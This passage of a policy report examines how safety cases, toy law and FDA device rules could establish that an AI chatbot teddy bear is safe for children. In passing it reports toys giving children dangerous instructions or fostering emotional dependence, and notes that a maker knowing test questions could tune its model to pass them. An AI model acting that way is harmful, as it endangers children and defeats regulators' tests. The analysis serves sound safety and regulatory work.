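| The argument stays valid after updates | A fixed model, and new tests for each new one | The supplier may change the model without notice | Yes, with the right contract |

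**Identifying the hazards.** The company can start from the toy tests by PIRG and Common Sense Media, then go through the bear part by part, as engineers do, asking how each could fail. The microphone could garble the child's words, or the filter could block a good reply. The internet connection could drop just after a child has said that someone is hurting her, so that the bear doesn't answer. This method is good at finding broken parts, but it can miss harms that occur when every part works, such as a child becoming dependent on the bear. The company can therefore show that it searched thoroughly, but not that its list of hazards is complete.

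Each hazard needs its own design control. The company can use a script or a time limit, and it can delete recordings to limit data exposure. To reduce emotional dependence, it could forbid lines such as Bondu's "I'm real as your friend" and stop the bear from asking a child to stay. These are sensible precautions, but the company has no study showing that they work, so for this hazard it can argue only that it did what seemed likely to help.

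**Keeping failures below the threshold.** Even 3 million clean test conversations would not remove the main defeater, because they may not resemble what children say at home. The test also counts only failures on the agreed list, so if the company overlooked a hazard in the first sub-claim, the bear could cause that harm every day and still pass. Even a valid pass would not satisfy a British nuclear inspector on its own. According to ONR, operators commonly make the mistake of meeting a numerical target without asking whether they could practicably reduce the risk further.

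The company would need separate evidence for the comparison with the tablet. It could run the same test conversations through a tablet chatbot, but it would also have to justify using that chatbot as the comparison.

**Detecting and correcting failures.** FoloToy's repair of Kumma is evidence that a maker can correct a known failure, but not that it can detect one, because outside testers found the problem. Parents won't reliably report failures, since they don't hear most of the conversations.

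Spot checks would not help much either. If the bear fails once per million conversations and staff read 10,000 random transcripts a year, they would find one serious failure per century on average. The company would have to check all 73 million conversations a year automatically. If the checker wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would face about 73,000 false alarms a year. At five minutes each, that is about 6,100 hours of work, or three or four full-time jobs. The company can afford this, but strangers would read children's private conversations, and the company would have to keep recordings that it would otherwise delete. Checking more thoroughly for missed distress therefore exposes more of children's data, and the company should disclose this in the safety case.

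**Staying valid after updates.** Lee and colleagues suggest checking that each new version is not significantly worse than the last, and monitoring safety measurements against preset limits. Relying only on the comparison between versions is risky. If every update could raise the failure rate by 10% and still pass, ten updates could raise it 2.6-fold. The company should therefore also test each version against the original threshold. These checks only work if the company knows when the model changes, so its contract must either keep one version in service or require notice before any change. Medical device law offers a way to approve some planned changes in advance.

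The company can't complete this safety case today, but it might complete one for a narrower claim, for example that a scripted bear never gives instructions for dangerous acts. That claim doesn't address most of critics' fears about attachment. If the company used the narrower case to justify selling the bear, a regulator could point to the missing sub-claims.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturers had finished a safety case for it the year before. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool" in *The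 Nimrod Review* (2009).

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the whole Nimrod safety case to the manufacturers. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft took no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. It left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the one that killed the crew, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes.

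Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones, and were written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find reasons it might not be. Some diagrams in goal structuring notation were yards long. Auditors tended to check whether staff had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. Haddon-Cave concluded that such documents had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

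A toy company could easily repeat these mistakes. It could pay a consultancy for 600 pages of filter statistics and choking-hazard certificates, with one paragraph on children who disclose abuse. Parents, teachers and children are in the position of the Nimrod's ground crew, since they know how a toy gets used at bedtime or passed to a younger brother. A safety case built mainly on the adult-only tests by PIRG and Common Sense Media would leave them out.

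Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving front-line staff a major role in writing them. The ministry's online procedure, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), still used the old name in July 2024. The name matters less than the other changes. A ten-page case that opens with the most serious unresolved hazard would be much more useful to a toy regulator than the 600 pages.

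### Confirmation bias and unknown hazards

The engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) examines how regulators use them to certify dangerous systems. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), one of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. Someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe will tend to find reasons why it is.

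For the bear, this bias could enter through a series of defensible choices. The team tests the bear on the subjects where Kumma failed, because those are well known, and it does well. When a tester gets a bad reply after 40 minutes, the team classes it as outside expected use. Early in the safety case, the team states as an assumption that a language model can imitate a 6-year-old, and later it treats this as a fact. ONR has found this last fault in real nuclear safety cases. The case now looks much stronger than the evidence behind it, although nobody on the team has lied.

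Opinions differ on how serious confirmation bias is in safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. In the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer replying to Leveson disagreed. The engineer had seen companies present the same case for the same equipment under safety case regimes and in civil aviation, with no sign of systematic bias. This is one person's experience, but companies want their products approved under any system, and a company that only has to pass a fixed list of tests can also choose its best results. A fixed list limits that choice, however, while whoever writes a safety case chooses the argument as well as the evidence.

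One remedy is to pay someone to attack the case. This critic would need access to the bear, the test records and the rejected results, and credit for each defeater found. Haddon-Cave, drawing on the safety engineer Tim Kelly, warned that organizations often have people who can build a case but lack people who can challenge it. Habli and colleagues describe a British defense model, the McDermid Square, which requires more argument, more evidence and more independent review as the problem and the solution become more novel. Both are new for a chatbot toy like the bear, so its case needs an especially strong challenge.

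Independent critics are less help with hazards that nobody has imagined. Before PIRG's tests, few people would have listed a product mishearing its own name as a shooting game among the hazards. Lee and colleagues accept that developers will discover some of an AI system's hazards only through testing, and one of their patterns allows for this. Developers add each newly found hazard to the case with an explanation and a fix, then run a new test to check the remaining risk. Free play with no set questions would help find such hazards, as would recording every surprise, even a harmless one. If new kinds of failure keep turning up at a steady rate, the company has good reason to think there are more. If they stop, the list is probably more complete than it was, but the testers may also have run out of ideas.

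The remaining defense is a regulator that is able and willing to refuse. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulator's culture among the criticisms of safety cases. The criticism is fair, because a weak regulator can approve a bad argument as easily as a good one. Refusal is easier under a ban that lasts until the product is found safe, because the regulator can leave the ban in place. But the regulator still needs people who can read the argument and test the bear themselves.

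### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

There is surprisingly little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, even though British regulators have relied on them for decades. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety on balance. The main study drew on interviews and earlier publications, and reports of successful projects amounted to detailed anecdotes. Industries that require safety cases also have trained operators, inspections and backup systems, so a good safety record in one of them doesn't show that safety cases work.

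It is hard to study whether one way of arguing for safety works better than another, because serious accidents are rare and no company wants to build the same aircraft twice to compare two methods. Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare a safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the standard paperwork for aircraft software by counting software-related safety incidents over five years. They think it plausible that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for a familiar braking system but would reduce incidents in an aircraft that taxis itself. If this untested hypothesis is right, a more rigorous argument should also help with a talking bear, because nobody has long experience with its failures.

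The weak record also undercuts a common argument for using safety cases in AI, that they have worked in dangerous industries. A better reason to ask the bear's company for one is that it would show a regulator which sub-claims lack support, even if nobody can say how many accidents this would prevent. The main alternative is to require every manufacturer of one kind of product to meet a detailed standard. Habli and colleagues consider this option credible, and nobody seems to have shown which approach makes products safer.

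## How toy safety law decides that a toy may be sold

Toy safety law sets one detailed standard for every manufacturer. Officials, companies and safety experts list the ways toys hurt children, such as choking, burns and lead poisoning, and write a physical test for each. A laboratory runs the tests that apply to a new toy, the company certifies that the toy passed, and the toy goes on sale. If the tests missed a danger, the company can recall the toy.

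The main American standard is ASTM F963, the *Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety*, published by ASTM International, a private organization. Congress made it mandatory in 2008, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces it. CPSC lists the standard's sections, which cover subjects from sharp edges and magnets to the length of yo-yo cords. According to the scope section of the 2023 edition, the standard covers hazards in normal use and after "reasonably foreseeable abuse", but does not claim to cover every conceivable hazard.

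### Pulling the eyes off a teddy bear

Suppose the talking bear's company also sells a silent teddy bear with plastic eyes for 2-year-olds. Federal rules ban toys for children under 3 that are small enough to choke on, or that contain or shed pieces that small. A laboratory decides what counts as small using a cylinder that an old CPSC fact sheet describes as 2.25 inches long and 1.25 inches wide. The cylinder is roughly the size of a young child's fully expanded throat, according to CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling*.

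The procedure comes from two federal regulations, eCFR's *Size requirements and test procedure* and eCFR's *Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys and other articles*. For the silent bear, the main steps are:

1. A technician tries to fit the whole bear into the cylinder without squashing it. It doesn't fit, so the test continues.
2. The technician drops the bear four times from 3 feet onto vinyl tile over concrete, letting it land at random angles, and examines it after each drop.
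3. On a fresh bear, the technician clamps an eye and twists it with a torque of 3 inch-pounds, first clockwise and then counterclockwise, holding it for ten seconds each way.
4. The technician pulls the same eye with a force of 15 pounds, first straight out and then sideways, again for ten seconds each. The bear's seams get a 15-pound pull too.
5. The technician puts any piece that has come off into the cylinder. If it fits entirely, in any position, the bear fails. Bits of fabric, yarn and fuzz don't count.

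The forces depend on the child's age. The figures for babies come from the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

| Test | Toys for children up to 18 months | Toys for children over 18 months and up to 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 10 times from 4.5 feet | 4 times from 3 feet |
| Twist | 2 inch-pounds | 3 inch-pounds |
| Pull | 10 pounds | 15 pounds |
| Press | 20 pounds | 25 pounds |

Toys for babies must survive more drops, from greater heights, than toys for toddlers, which must instead withstand more force from a child's hands. These tests are a crude model of what children do to toys, but two laboratories that test the same toy should nearly always agree on whether it passes.

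### Certificates and recalls

Federal law requires an outside laboratory to test nearly all products for children aged 12 or younger. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, the commission has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide for this work. The manufacturer or importer then issues a Children's Product Certificate. CPSC requires the certificate to identify the product, the safety rules it meets, the company certifying it, the person who keeps the test records, the laboratory, and the dates and places of manufacture and testing.

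If the company makes a material change to a toy, such as using a different plastic for the eyes, it has to retest whatever the change affects and issue a new certificate. A company that keeps making the same toy must also test it periodically.

Once the toy is on sale, the company has to report harm to the commission. In a speech at the Toy Fair trade show, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Feldman (2026) counted 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025 and 26 million recalled products. These figures don't show how often a properly certified toy turns out to be dangerous, because they cover all kinds of consumer products and many of the recalled items may never have met the rules.

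A new hazard can take years to get its own test, even in a product that is much easier to write a test for than a language model. Water beads are small balls that swell when wet, including inside a child who swallows them. ASTM F963 already limited expanding materials in general, but in July 2024 an ASTM subcommittee began work on requirements specific to water beads. ASTM International's *Revision of F963-23 Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety* (2024) lists that proposal as having negative votes to resolve.

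### How a few tests stand in for everything a child might do

A child can do as many things to a teddy bear as she can say to it. She might throw it downstairs, slam its head in a door or give it to the dog. Toy regulators decide what use and abuse they can reasonably foresee, then choose a few severe examples to represent it instead of trying to list everything a child might do.

Several rules require the laboratory to test for the worst case. When the technician could apply a force in more than one way, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the way that produces "the most severe conditions". Under eCFR's *Performance*, an electric toy must run for six hours without creating a hazard, even in "the most hazardous position in which the toy can be left". A toy must pass the strictest age group's tests if it is meant for several age groups, or if the company's age label doesn't match how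 children customarily use that kind of toy.

Testing a few samples of a toy works because physical stresses can be ranked by severity. If a teddy bear's eye stays on under a 15-pound pull, it will almost certainly stay on under a 5-pound pull, so one test also covers gentler pulls. An eye might still come loose after a thousand small tugs, but the ranking is reliable enough that a laboratory can learn a great deal from a handful of bears, provided the factory keeps using the same thread and stitching.

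Nobody has a comparable ranking for conversations. Testers might treat a blunt demand for instructions on lighting a match as the severe case, and the talking bear might refuse it every time. But the bear could still explain matches to a child who asks how to make the candles on a pretend cake look real. Angell and colleagues showed that a harmless-looking rewording can sharply raise the risk. The bear may also answer the same question differently tomorrow, whereas a seam that holds today will probably still hold.

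### Why American toy law stops at physical harm

ASTM F963 limits how loud a talking bear can be and sets requirements for its seams and batteries. Nothing in CPSC's summary of the standard concerns what a toy says. A bear could therefore have a valid certificate and still tell a 5-year-old where to find kitchen knives.

In January 2026, three senators asked the commission to deal with the risks of AI in toys (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*). Feldman, the commission's acting chairman, replied on February 13. According to the legal blog Retail Consumer Products Law, he wrote that the commission was neither equipped nor authorized by Congress to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys Passes* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026) describes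 the limit more mildly, as a lack of explicit authority over non-physical hazards. Congress could settle the question by granting that authority, but Duckworth's own bill, S. 5171, provides only for a study and a plan.

In the Toy Fair speech three days later, Feldman also excluded physical harm that a product's "physical characteristics or operation" did not directly cause. It is unclear whether this excludes the most obvious danger, that a child burns herself after the bear explains how to light a match. The burn is a physical injury, but its immediate cause is the match. Talking is arguably how the bear operates, so the commission could act, but a company's lawyers would say that the bear only supplied information, as a library book might.

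Feldman added that the commission's injury data contained no evidence that AI in toys had injured a child. That is mildly reassuring about common accidents such as overheating batteries. It is much weaker evidence about harm from conversation, because a doctor who treats a child burned by matches would probably record the matches but not ask what the child's teddy bear had said.

### What the toy industry is writing

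Feldman told the toy makers that the commission was looking to them to set standards. This is usual because American law prefers standards that industry, consumer groups and technical experts develop together. F963 itself became law this way. But Feldman wanted standards that fit the commission's view that its powers cover only physical injury, so the commission would apparently not enforce even an excellent industry test for missed distress.

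The Toy Association, the American trade group that opposed the state bans, points out that toys already have to meet more than 100 standards and tests for physical safety. The association said in March, in *AI in Toys* (2026), that it was working with member companies and outside lawyers on "rigorous, voluntary AI guidelines" for toys. Careful companies may well follow them, but a company that sells cheap talking toys online and has never joined the association would have little reason to. A parent can't tell from the box which kind of company made the toy.

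ASTM International also has a broader guide, F3463, for internet-connected products, which now covers AI, according to its announcement *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard*. Travis Norton, an ASTM member, said companies should assess the safety of any consumer product that uses AI before selling it. He named malfunctions, inadequate safeguards, users' misunderstandings and weak cybersecurity as hazards. These could include a toy bear that gives dangerous instructions, but a guide for everything from smart home devices to autonomous robots is unlikely to specify how a toy should answer a frightened 6-year-old.

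The second is a "risk matrix" for companies that use generative AI in services for children. BBB National Programs, which runs industry self-regulation schemes, developed it over 15 months with companies including toy brands. It helps a company identify risks in advertising, privacy and safety, which is useful at the design stage, but the company still has to show that those risks are small enough.

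### Europe's general duty not to harm children's health

The European Union applies a broader test to toys. Its *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Toy Safety Regulation, replaces a 2009 directive and covers toys for children under 14. It entered into force on January 1, 2026, but most of it applies only from August 1, 2030, five months before California's ban ends.

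The regulation sets particular requirements for physical, chemical and electrical hazards, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity. It also has a general requirement that a toy must not present a risk to anyone's safety or health when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". The general requirement exists partly to cover hazards that nobody has written a test for. A talking bear needs a rule like this, but the requirement doesn't specify a failure rate or a way to measure one.

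Before selling a toy, a manufacturer must complete a safety assessment of the toy's hazards and children's exposure to them. According to the regulation's preamble, the assessment of a digitally connected toy should include "any risk posed to mental health", where appropriate. The European Parliament's *Toy safety* presents this as one of the new protections. But the binding article on the assessment lists only the traditional hazards, and also requires makers of toys with AI to take account of children's particular vulnerabilities.

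In EU law, a preamble can guide how courts read the articles but doesn't create duties by itself. A manufacturer could argue that legislators deliberately left mental health out of the article, since they mentioned it in the preamble. A regulator could reply that the general requirement protects "health" without limiting it to physical health. The regulator's reading seems stronger, because otherwise the sentence in the preamble would have almost no effect.

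A manufacturer can certify a toy itself if recognized European standards cover all the relevant safety requirements that the assessment identified. Otherwise, an independent body has to examine the toy. A company that lists emotional dependence as a hazard, and finds no standard for it, would therefore seem to need an outside examination, but it might not need one if it left dependence off its list. The preamble makes this even less clear by referring only to standards for the particular requirements, none of which concerns conversation.

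The Toy Safety Regulation leaves hazards specific to AI to the EU's AI Act. Under that act, a toy is high-risk if it contains an AI system as a "safety component" and needs third-party assessment under toy law. High-risk status brings duties such as managing risks and keeping technical records. Software that stops a ride-on car from hitting a wall is clearly a safety component. The maker of a talking bear could argue that its language model isn't one, because the model is there to chat. However, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 also treats a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health or safety, which could include a model that tells a child where to find matches.

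The high-risk rules for AI inside products start on August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists toys among those products. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 set this date by postponing parts of the AI Act, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The AI rules will operate alongside the old toy directive for two years, until the new toy regulation applies.

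European inspectors have clearer instructions for checking whether a stranger could hack a toy than for checking whether it gives a child bad advice. An internet-connected toy that can speak or film needs a third-party cybersecurity assessment unless the manufacturer has applied certain recognized standards or certification schemes.

The regulation would also make a national ban like California's harder to pass. From August 2030, no EU country may block a toy on health and safety grounds if the toy complies with the regulation. Authorities can still withdraw a toy that passes every specific test but endangers children. They would have to show that the toy presents a risk, whereas under a ban that lasts until a product is found safe, the company has to show that the risk is acceptable.

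### Maryland's bill and other attempts to fill the gap

Maryland came closest to requiring American toy makers to assess conversation before sale. In February 2026, legislators from both parties introduced the Maryland Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act, which did not become law. According to Retail Consumer Products Law, the bill would have required manufacturers to complete a child safety assessment before selling a new AI toy, and by January 1, 2027 for toys already on the market. A review panel in the attorney general's office would have audited toys, evaluated industry standards and reported to the legislature every year. Violations could have cost up to $50,000 each and led to mandatory recalls.

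The bill also prohibited AI toys from generating sexual, violent or emotionally manipulative content, or instructions for harmful behavior. Read literally, this allows no failures, and the maker of a toy with a free-running language model can't prove that it will never fail. The prohibition would have worked better for penalizing violations than for deciding whether a toy may be sold.

Another provision required a toy to enter a "safe mode" automatically whenever it received harmful or unknown inputs. For a scripted doll, an unknown input is any remark its writers did not predict. Almost every sentence said to a chatbot is new, so a chatbot toy would spend most of its time in safe mode unless its maker defined "unknown" more narrowly.

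Some states have instead passed rules for chatbots in general that could also apply to toys. According to The Toy Association, Washington's legislature required hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and Oregon's required a reminder every three hours to take a break. An inspector can check these requirements by timing the reminders. Both legislatures also set limits on chatbots fostering emotional attachment or simulating emotional dependence, which would be much harder to check.

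A private organization may write the first detailed test. On May 5, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced a laboratory that will test AI products for children, publish the results and set standards for children's safety, health and development. The laboratory can't stop anyone from selling a toy, but a retailer could require toys to pass its tests, and Amazon now needs some basis for its own safety checks. The standards will be more useful if they separate serious failures from minor ones, which the organization's 27% figure did not do.

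### Applying the method to conversation

The paperwork that toy law requires would need only small changes to cover chatbot toys. A Children's Product Certificate must describe the product in enough detail to match the certificate to every item it covers and no others. For a chatbot toy, that description would have to include the version of the language model, the maker's standing instructions and the filter settings. A new model would then count as a material change, like a new plastic. Today, companies have to retest only for the rules that a change affects, and no rule covers conversation, so swapping the model wouldn't trigger a test of what the toy says.

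The rule about age labels would also transfer well. If a company labels its bear for ages 5 to 7 but 3-year-olds commonly play with that kind of toy, the laboratory should test it for 3-year-olds too. This would protect younger siblings better than a line in the instructions would.

Foreseeable abuse is a good guide to which conversations to test. A laboratory can foresee that a child may ask for the same forbidden thing twenty times, claim to be 15, talk for an hour at bedtime or confide that someone is hurting her. The laboratory can run a 15-pound pull as a single test, but it would have to try many wordings of each of these conversations, repeat them, and report a failure rate with a margin of error. The result would also depend on graders, who may disagree about a reply, whereas technicians rarely disagree about whether a plastic eye fits into a cylinder.

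A laboratory testing conversational toys couldn't publish its exact questions. Federal regulators first published the drop and pull tests in 1975, and manufacturers can safely know them in advance because the only way to pass a 15-pound pull on a toy's eye is to attach the eye firmly. A chatbot maker that knew the questions could adjust its toy to answer those well and little else. A regulator could publish the kinds of conversation it will test and how it will grade them, but should keep the wording secret and change it regularly.

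The European Union limits how loud toys can be, even though it acknowledges that researchers don't know precisely how sound from toys affects children. It based the limits on the noise level at which employers must start protecting workers. A regulator could similarly cap the length of a toy bear's conversations as a precaution, but it would have no comparable workplace limit to base the cap on, so the number would be closer to a guess.

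Recalls would be much faster for a talking bear than for a silent one, because the company can change the remote model overnight for every bear it has sold, without asking parents to mail anything back. A change to the model can also make all of those bears worse overnight, whereas a manufacturer can't alter silent bears it has already sold.

A recall also depends on somebody noticing the harm. When a child chokes on a toy's plastic eye, parents and doctors can see the harm and identify its cause. A child with a conversational bear who gradually loses interest in her friends could be lonely for many reasons, and a short laboratory test of the bear can't reproduce that process. To find out whether the bear contributes, researchers would have to follow children over time, as they do in clinical studies of medical devices.

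## How medical device law decides that a product is safe enough

American medical device law puts a heavier burden of proof on the seller than toy law does. Before a company can sell a new high-risk device, such as an artificial heart valve, it has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence from patients who have used it. The agency then decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. If there isn't, the device stays off the market until the company produces better evidence. A toy ban that lasts until toys are found to be safe would work in much the same way.

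### Safe for a stated use

The FDA treats a device as safe when its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, provided that people use it as intended and receive adequate warnings. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the agency to consider who will use the device, under what conditions, how the probable benefit compares with any probable injury or illness, and how reliable the device is. A one-in-a-hundred risk of death can therefore be acceptable for a heart valve if most of the patients who receive it would soon die without it, but not for a wrinkle treatment.

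The company states the intended use, meaning what the device is for and who should use it, and the FDA judges the device for that use. A chatbot that treats mild depression in adults who also see a therapist would need different evidence from identical software that treats severe depression in teenagers.

The FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence", which includes well-controlled trials. Under the U.S. Code, it can also accept other evidence of effectiveness if qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude from it that the device works. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions can't establish that a device is safe, but the agency may use them as a reason to doubt its safety. A toy regulator could treat the consumer groups' transcripts the same way.

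### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors and other Class I devices have to follow general rules on matters such as manufacturing and labeling. Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, may also have to meet "special controls", such as a performance test written for that type of device. Class III is for the highest risks. Many low-risk devices need no review before sale, but the rest mostly reach the market in one of these ways:

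| Route | When a company uses it | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence, known as 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the old one |
| De Novo classification | The device is new in kind, but its risk is low or moderate | General rules, and usually special controls, are enough to manage its risks |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | The company's own evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

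Equivalence is usually the cheapest route, but the older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, and perhaps nobody ever showed that the oldest was safe. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told FDA advisers that this route is inappropriate for AI mental health tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

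When the FDA finds that a new device is not equivalent to anything on sale, the device starts in Class III, the strictest class, as FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains. The company then has to persuade the agency that the device belongs in a lower one.

If talking bears were medical devices, De Novo classification might suit the first one. For a Class II device, federal regulations (eCFR) require the company to propose special controls for each risk and identify the tests that support them. If the FDA agreed, later bears of the same type would have to meet the same controls. The first successful applicant would in effect draft the kind of standard that supporters of California's ban hoped someone would write.

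### The restriction on silicone breast implants

Silicone gel breast implants are probably the closest precedent for a sales ban that ended because of evidence. They were already on sale when Congress created the modern device law in 1976, so manufacturers could sell new versions by showing they were equivalent to old ones. The FDA moved implants into Class III in 1988 but, according to its *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline*, did not require applications for premarket approval until April 1991. By then, surgeons had been using the implants for almost thirty years.

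Several manufacturers applied, and an advisory panel met in November 1991 to discuss the applications. The FDA then asked the industry to stop selling the implants while it reviewed new information, and called this a voluntary moratorium. After a second panel meeting in February 1992, the agency concluded that none of the applications contained enough data to support approval.

Women had reported pain, deformity and serious illness after their implants leaked or ruptured. But the FDA did not have to prove that the implants had caused the illnesses. Its reason for acting was "inadequate information to demonstrate that breast implants were safe and effective" (Washington Post, quoted in Cupaiuolo, 2006, *FDA Approves Silicone Breast Implants*).

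The FDA judged that public health required an exception to the restriction, so women who needed reconstruction or a replacement for an existing implant could still get implants by joining a study. The agency excluded women who wanted implants for cosmetic reasons until 1998, when it began allowing limited numbers of them into trials.

Those trials, called core studies, supplied most of the missing evidence. The FDA approved the plan for Allergan's study in June 1998, when the company was named Inamed, and the plan for Mentor's in August 2000. Allergan enrolled 715 women and Mentor 1,008. Allergan applied for approval in December 2002 and Mentor in December 2003.

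Experts disagreed about the results. In October 2003 a panel voted 9 to 6 to recommend Allergan's implants, with conditions. At another meeting in April 2005, panelists considered an updated application and voted 5 to 4 against Allergan's implants but 7 to 2 in favor of Mentor's. The FDA approved both companies' implants in November 2006. A finding of safety can therefore depend on who decides, even when everyone has the same data.

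According to FDA's *Breast Implant Questions and Answers* (2006), the agency's decision on silicone implants relied on four years of core study data from Allergan and three from Mentor, along with laboratory tests, published research, other clinical data and factory inspections. The core studies were good at measuring common problems. A silicone implant can rupture without symptoms, so some women had regular MRI scans. Among the women scanned in Mentor's study, the rupture rate after three years was 0.5% for first cosmetic implants and 7.7% for cosmetic replacements.

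Other studies, including a report by the Institute of Medicine, had meanwhile found no convincing evidence to support the fear that implants caused connective tissue disease or cancer, according to Plastic Surgery Practice's *Silicone Implant Postapproval Studies*.

The approval came with conditions. For cosmetic use, companies could market the implants only to women aged 22 or older, partly because younger women might not be mature enough to weigh the risks. FDA's *Update on the Safety of Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implants* (2011) lists six follow-up studies that each company also had to carry out. Of the two main studies, one extended the core study to ten years, and the other followed more than 40,000 new patients for the same length of time to look for rare harms. The other four covered why implants failed, whether patients understood the labels, how doctors used the implants, and what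 had happened to women who received them during the restriction.

### What the follow-up found

Each company recruited its 40,000 women but lost track of many. The later figures in the table come from the FDA's *Allergan Natrelle* and *Mentor MemoryGel*.

| Study | Women enrolled | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Allergan core | 715 | 66% at ten years |
| Mentor core | 1,008 | 59% at nine years |
| Allergan large | More than 40,000 | Two-year data for 71% |
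| Mentor large | More than 40,000 | Three-year data for 21% |

The results could be badly wrong if the missing women differed from those who stayed, for example because dissatisfied patients had changed surgeons. The FDA acknowledged in 2011 that low follow-up could hide very rare complications. It still concluded that the implants were reasonably safe, although up to one in five women with first cosmetic implants and one in two with first reconstructions needed them removed within ten years.

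Reports of individual cases revealed the most important new harm. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA stands by silicone breast implants* reported that by 2011 the FDA knew of 60 cases worldwide of a rare cancer, anaplastic large cell lymphoma, in women with silicone or saline implants. Between 5 and 10 million women had implants, so the rate of known cases was at most about one per 83,000 women. At that rate, the two core studies, with 1,723 women, had only about a 2% chance of including a case. Even the two large studies together would probably have included only about one, which would not have been enough to show what caused the cancer.

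The number of known cases then grew almost tenfold. In July 2019, after counting 573 cases and 33 deaths, the FDA asked Allergan to recall its Biocell textured implants. The recall included textured versions of the silicone implants that the FDA had approved in 2006.

So the wait produced evidence, but slowly and incompletely. The first core study began six years after the FDA found the data insufficient. Manufacturers could still sell saline implants in the meantime, which may have made them less eager to start. Approval came eight years after that study began. California's ban on chatbot toys lasts little more than four years, so even a similar study begun the day the ban was signed would have been too late.

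A newer Mentor implant had better data behind it when it was approved in 2013. According to FDA's *Mentor MemoryShape Silicone-Filled Breast Implants*, the company already had six years of data from a study of 955 women, and the required new follow-up study covered about 2,500 women instead of 40,000. A smaller study can be more useful than a much larger one if it loses fewer participants.

### What the FDA's advisers want from chatbots

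The FDA has not yet reviewed an open-ended therapy chatbot in this way, but it has asked outside experts how it should. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI in medical devices. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) describes the problem as "potentially unbounded outputs", a problem the bear also has.

Committee members wanted companies to disclose a device's underlying model, guardrails and known ways of failing before selling it. They also wanted error rates, the severity of the errors, stress tests, and results for different groups of patients. After sale, they wanted automated checks for false statements, harm to patients and "drift", a gradual change in how well a device performs. One suggestion was a limited release before the full one. The committee recognized that a company that rents its model might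 not be able to supply all of this.

A year later the committee discussed a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot that gives therapy at home to adults with major depression who aren't seeing a therapist. Members thought it could help people who otherwise get no care. But they wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, participants who resembled real patients, and a measure of how often the chatbot missed signs of danger. Testing would begin under clinicians' supervision and proceed in steps. Once the product was on sale, the company would have to watch for drift and overuse, collect reports of harm, and keep the chatbot within its original purpose.

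The committee became more cautious as the FDA removed doctors from the scenario. Members would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression that a professional had already diagnosed. They thought current AI could not reliably diagnose depression by itself, because diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicide risk.

For patients aged 21 and under, the committee wanted a much higher standard of evidence. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members called for large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, and for devices designed separately for each age group. Members were also strongly uncomfortable with children using any such device without a clinician.

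A talking bear is made for young children, involves no clinician and can be bought by anyone, so it combines the features that worried the committee most. But the committee was discussing treatment for people who are ill, and most children who get a bear are not ill. Its advice applies best to the minority of conversations in which a child is in distress.

### An exam for software

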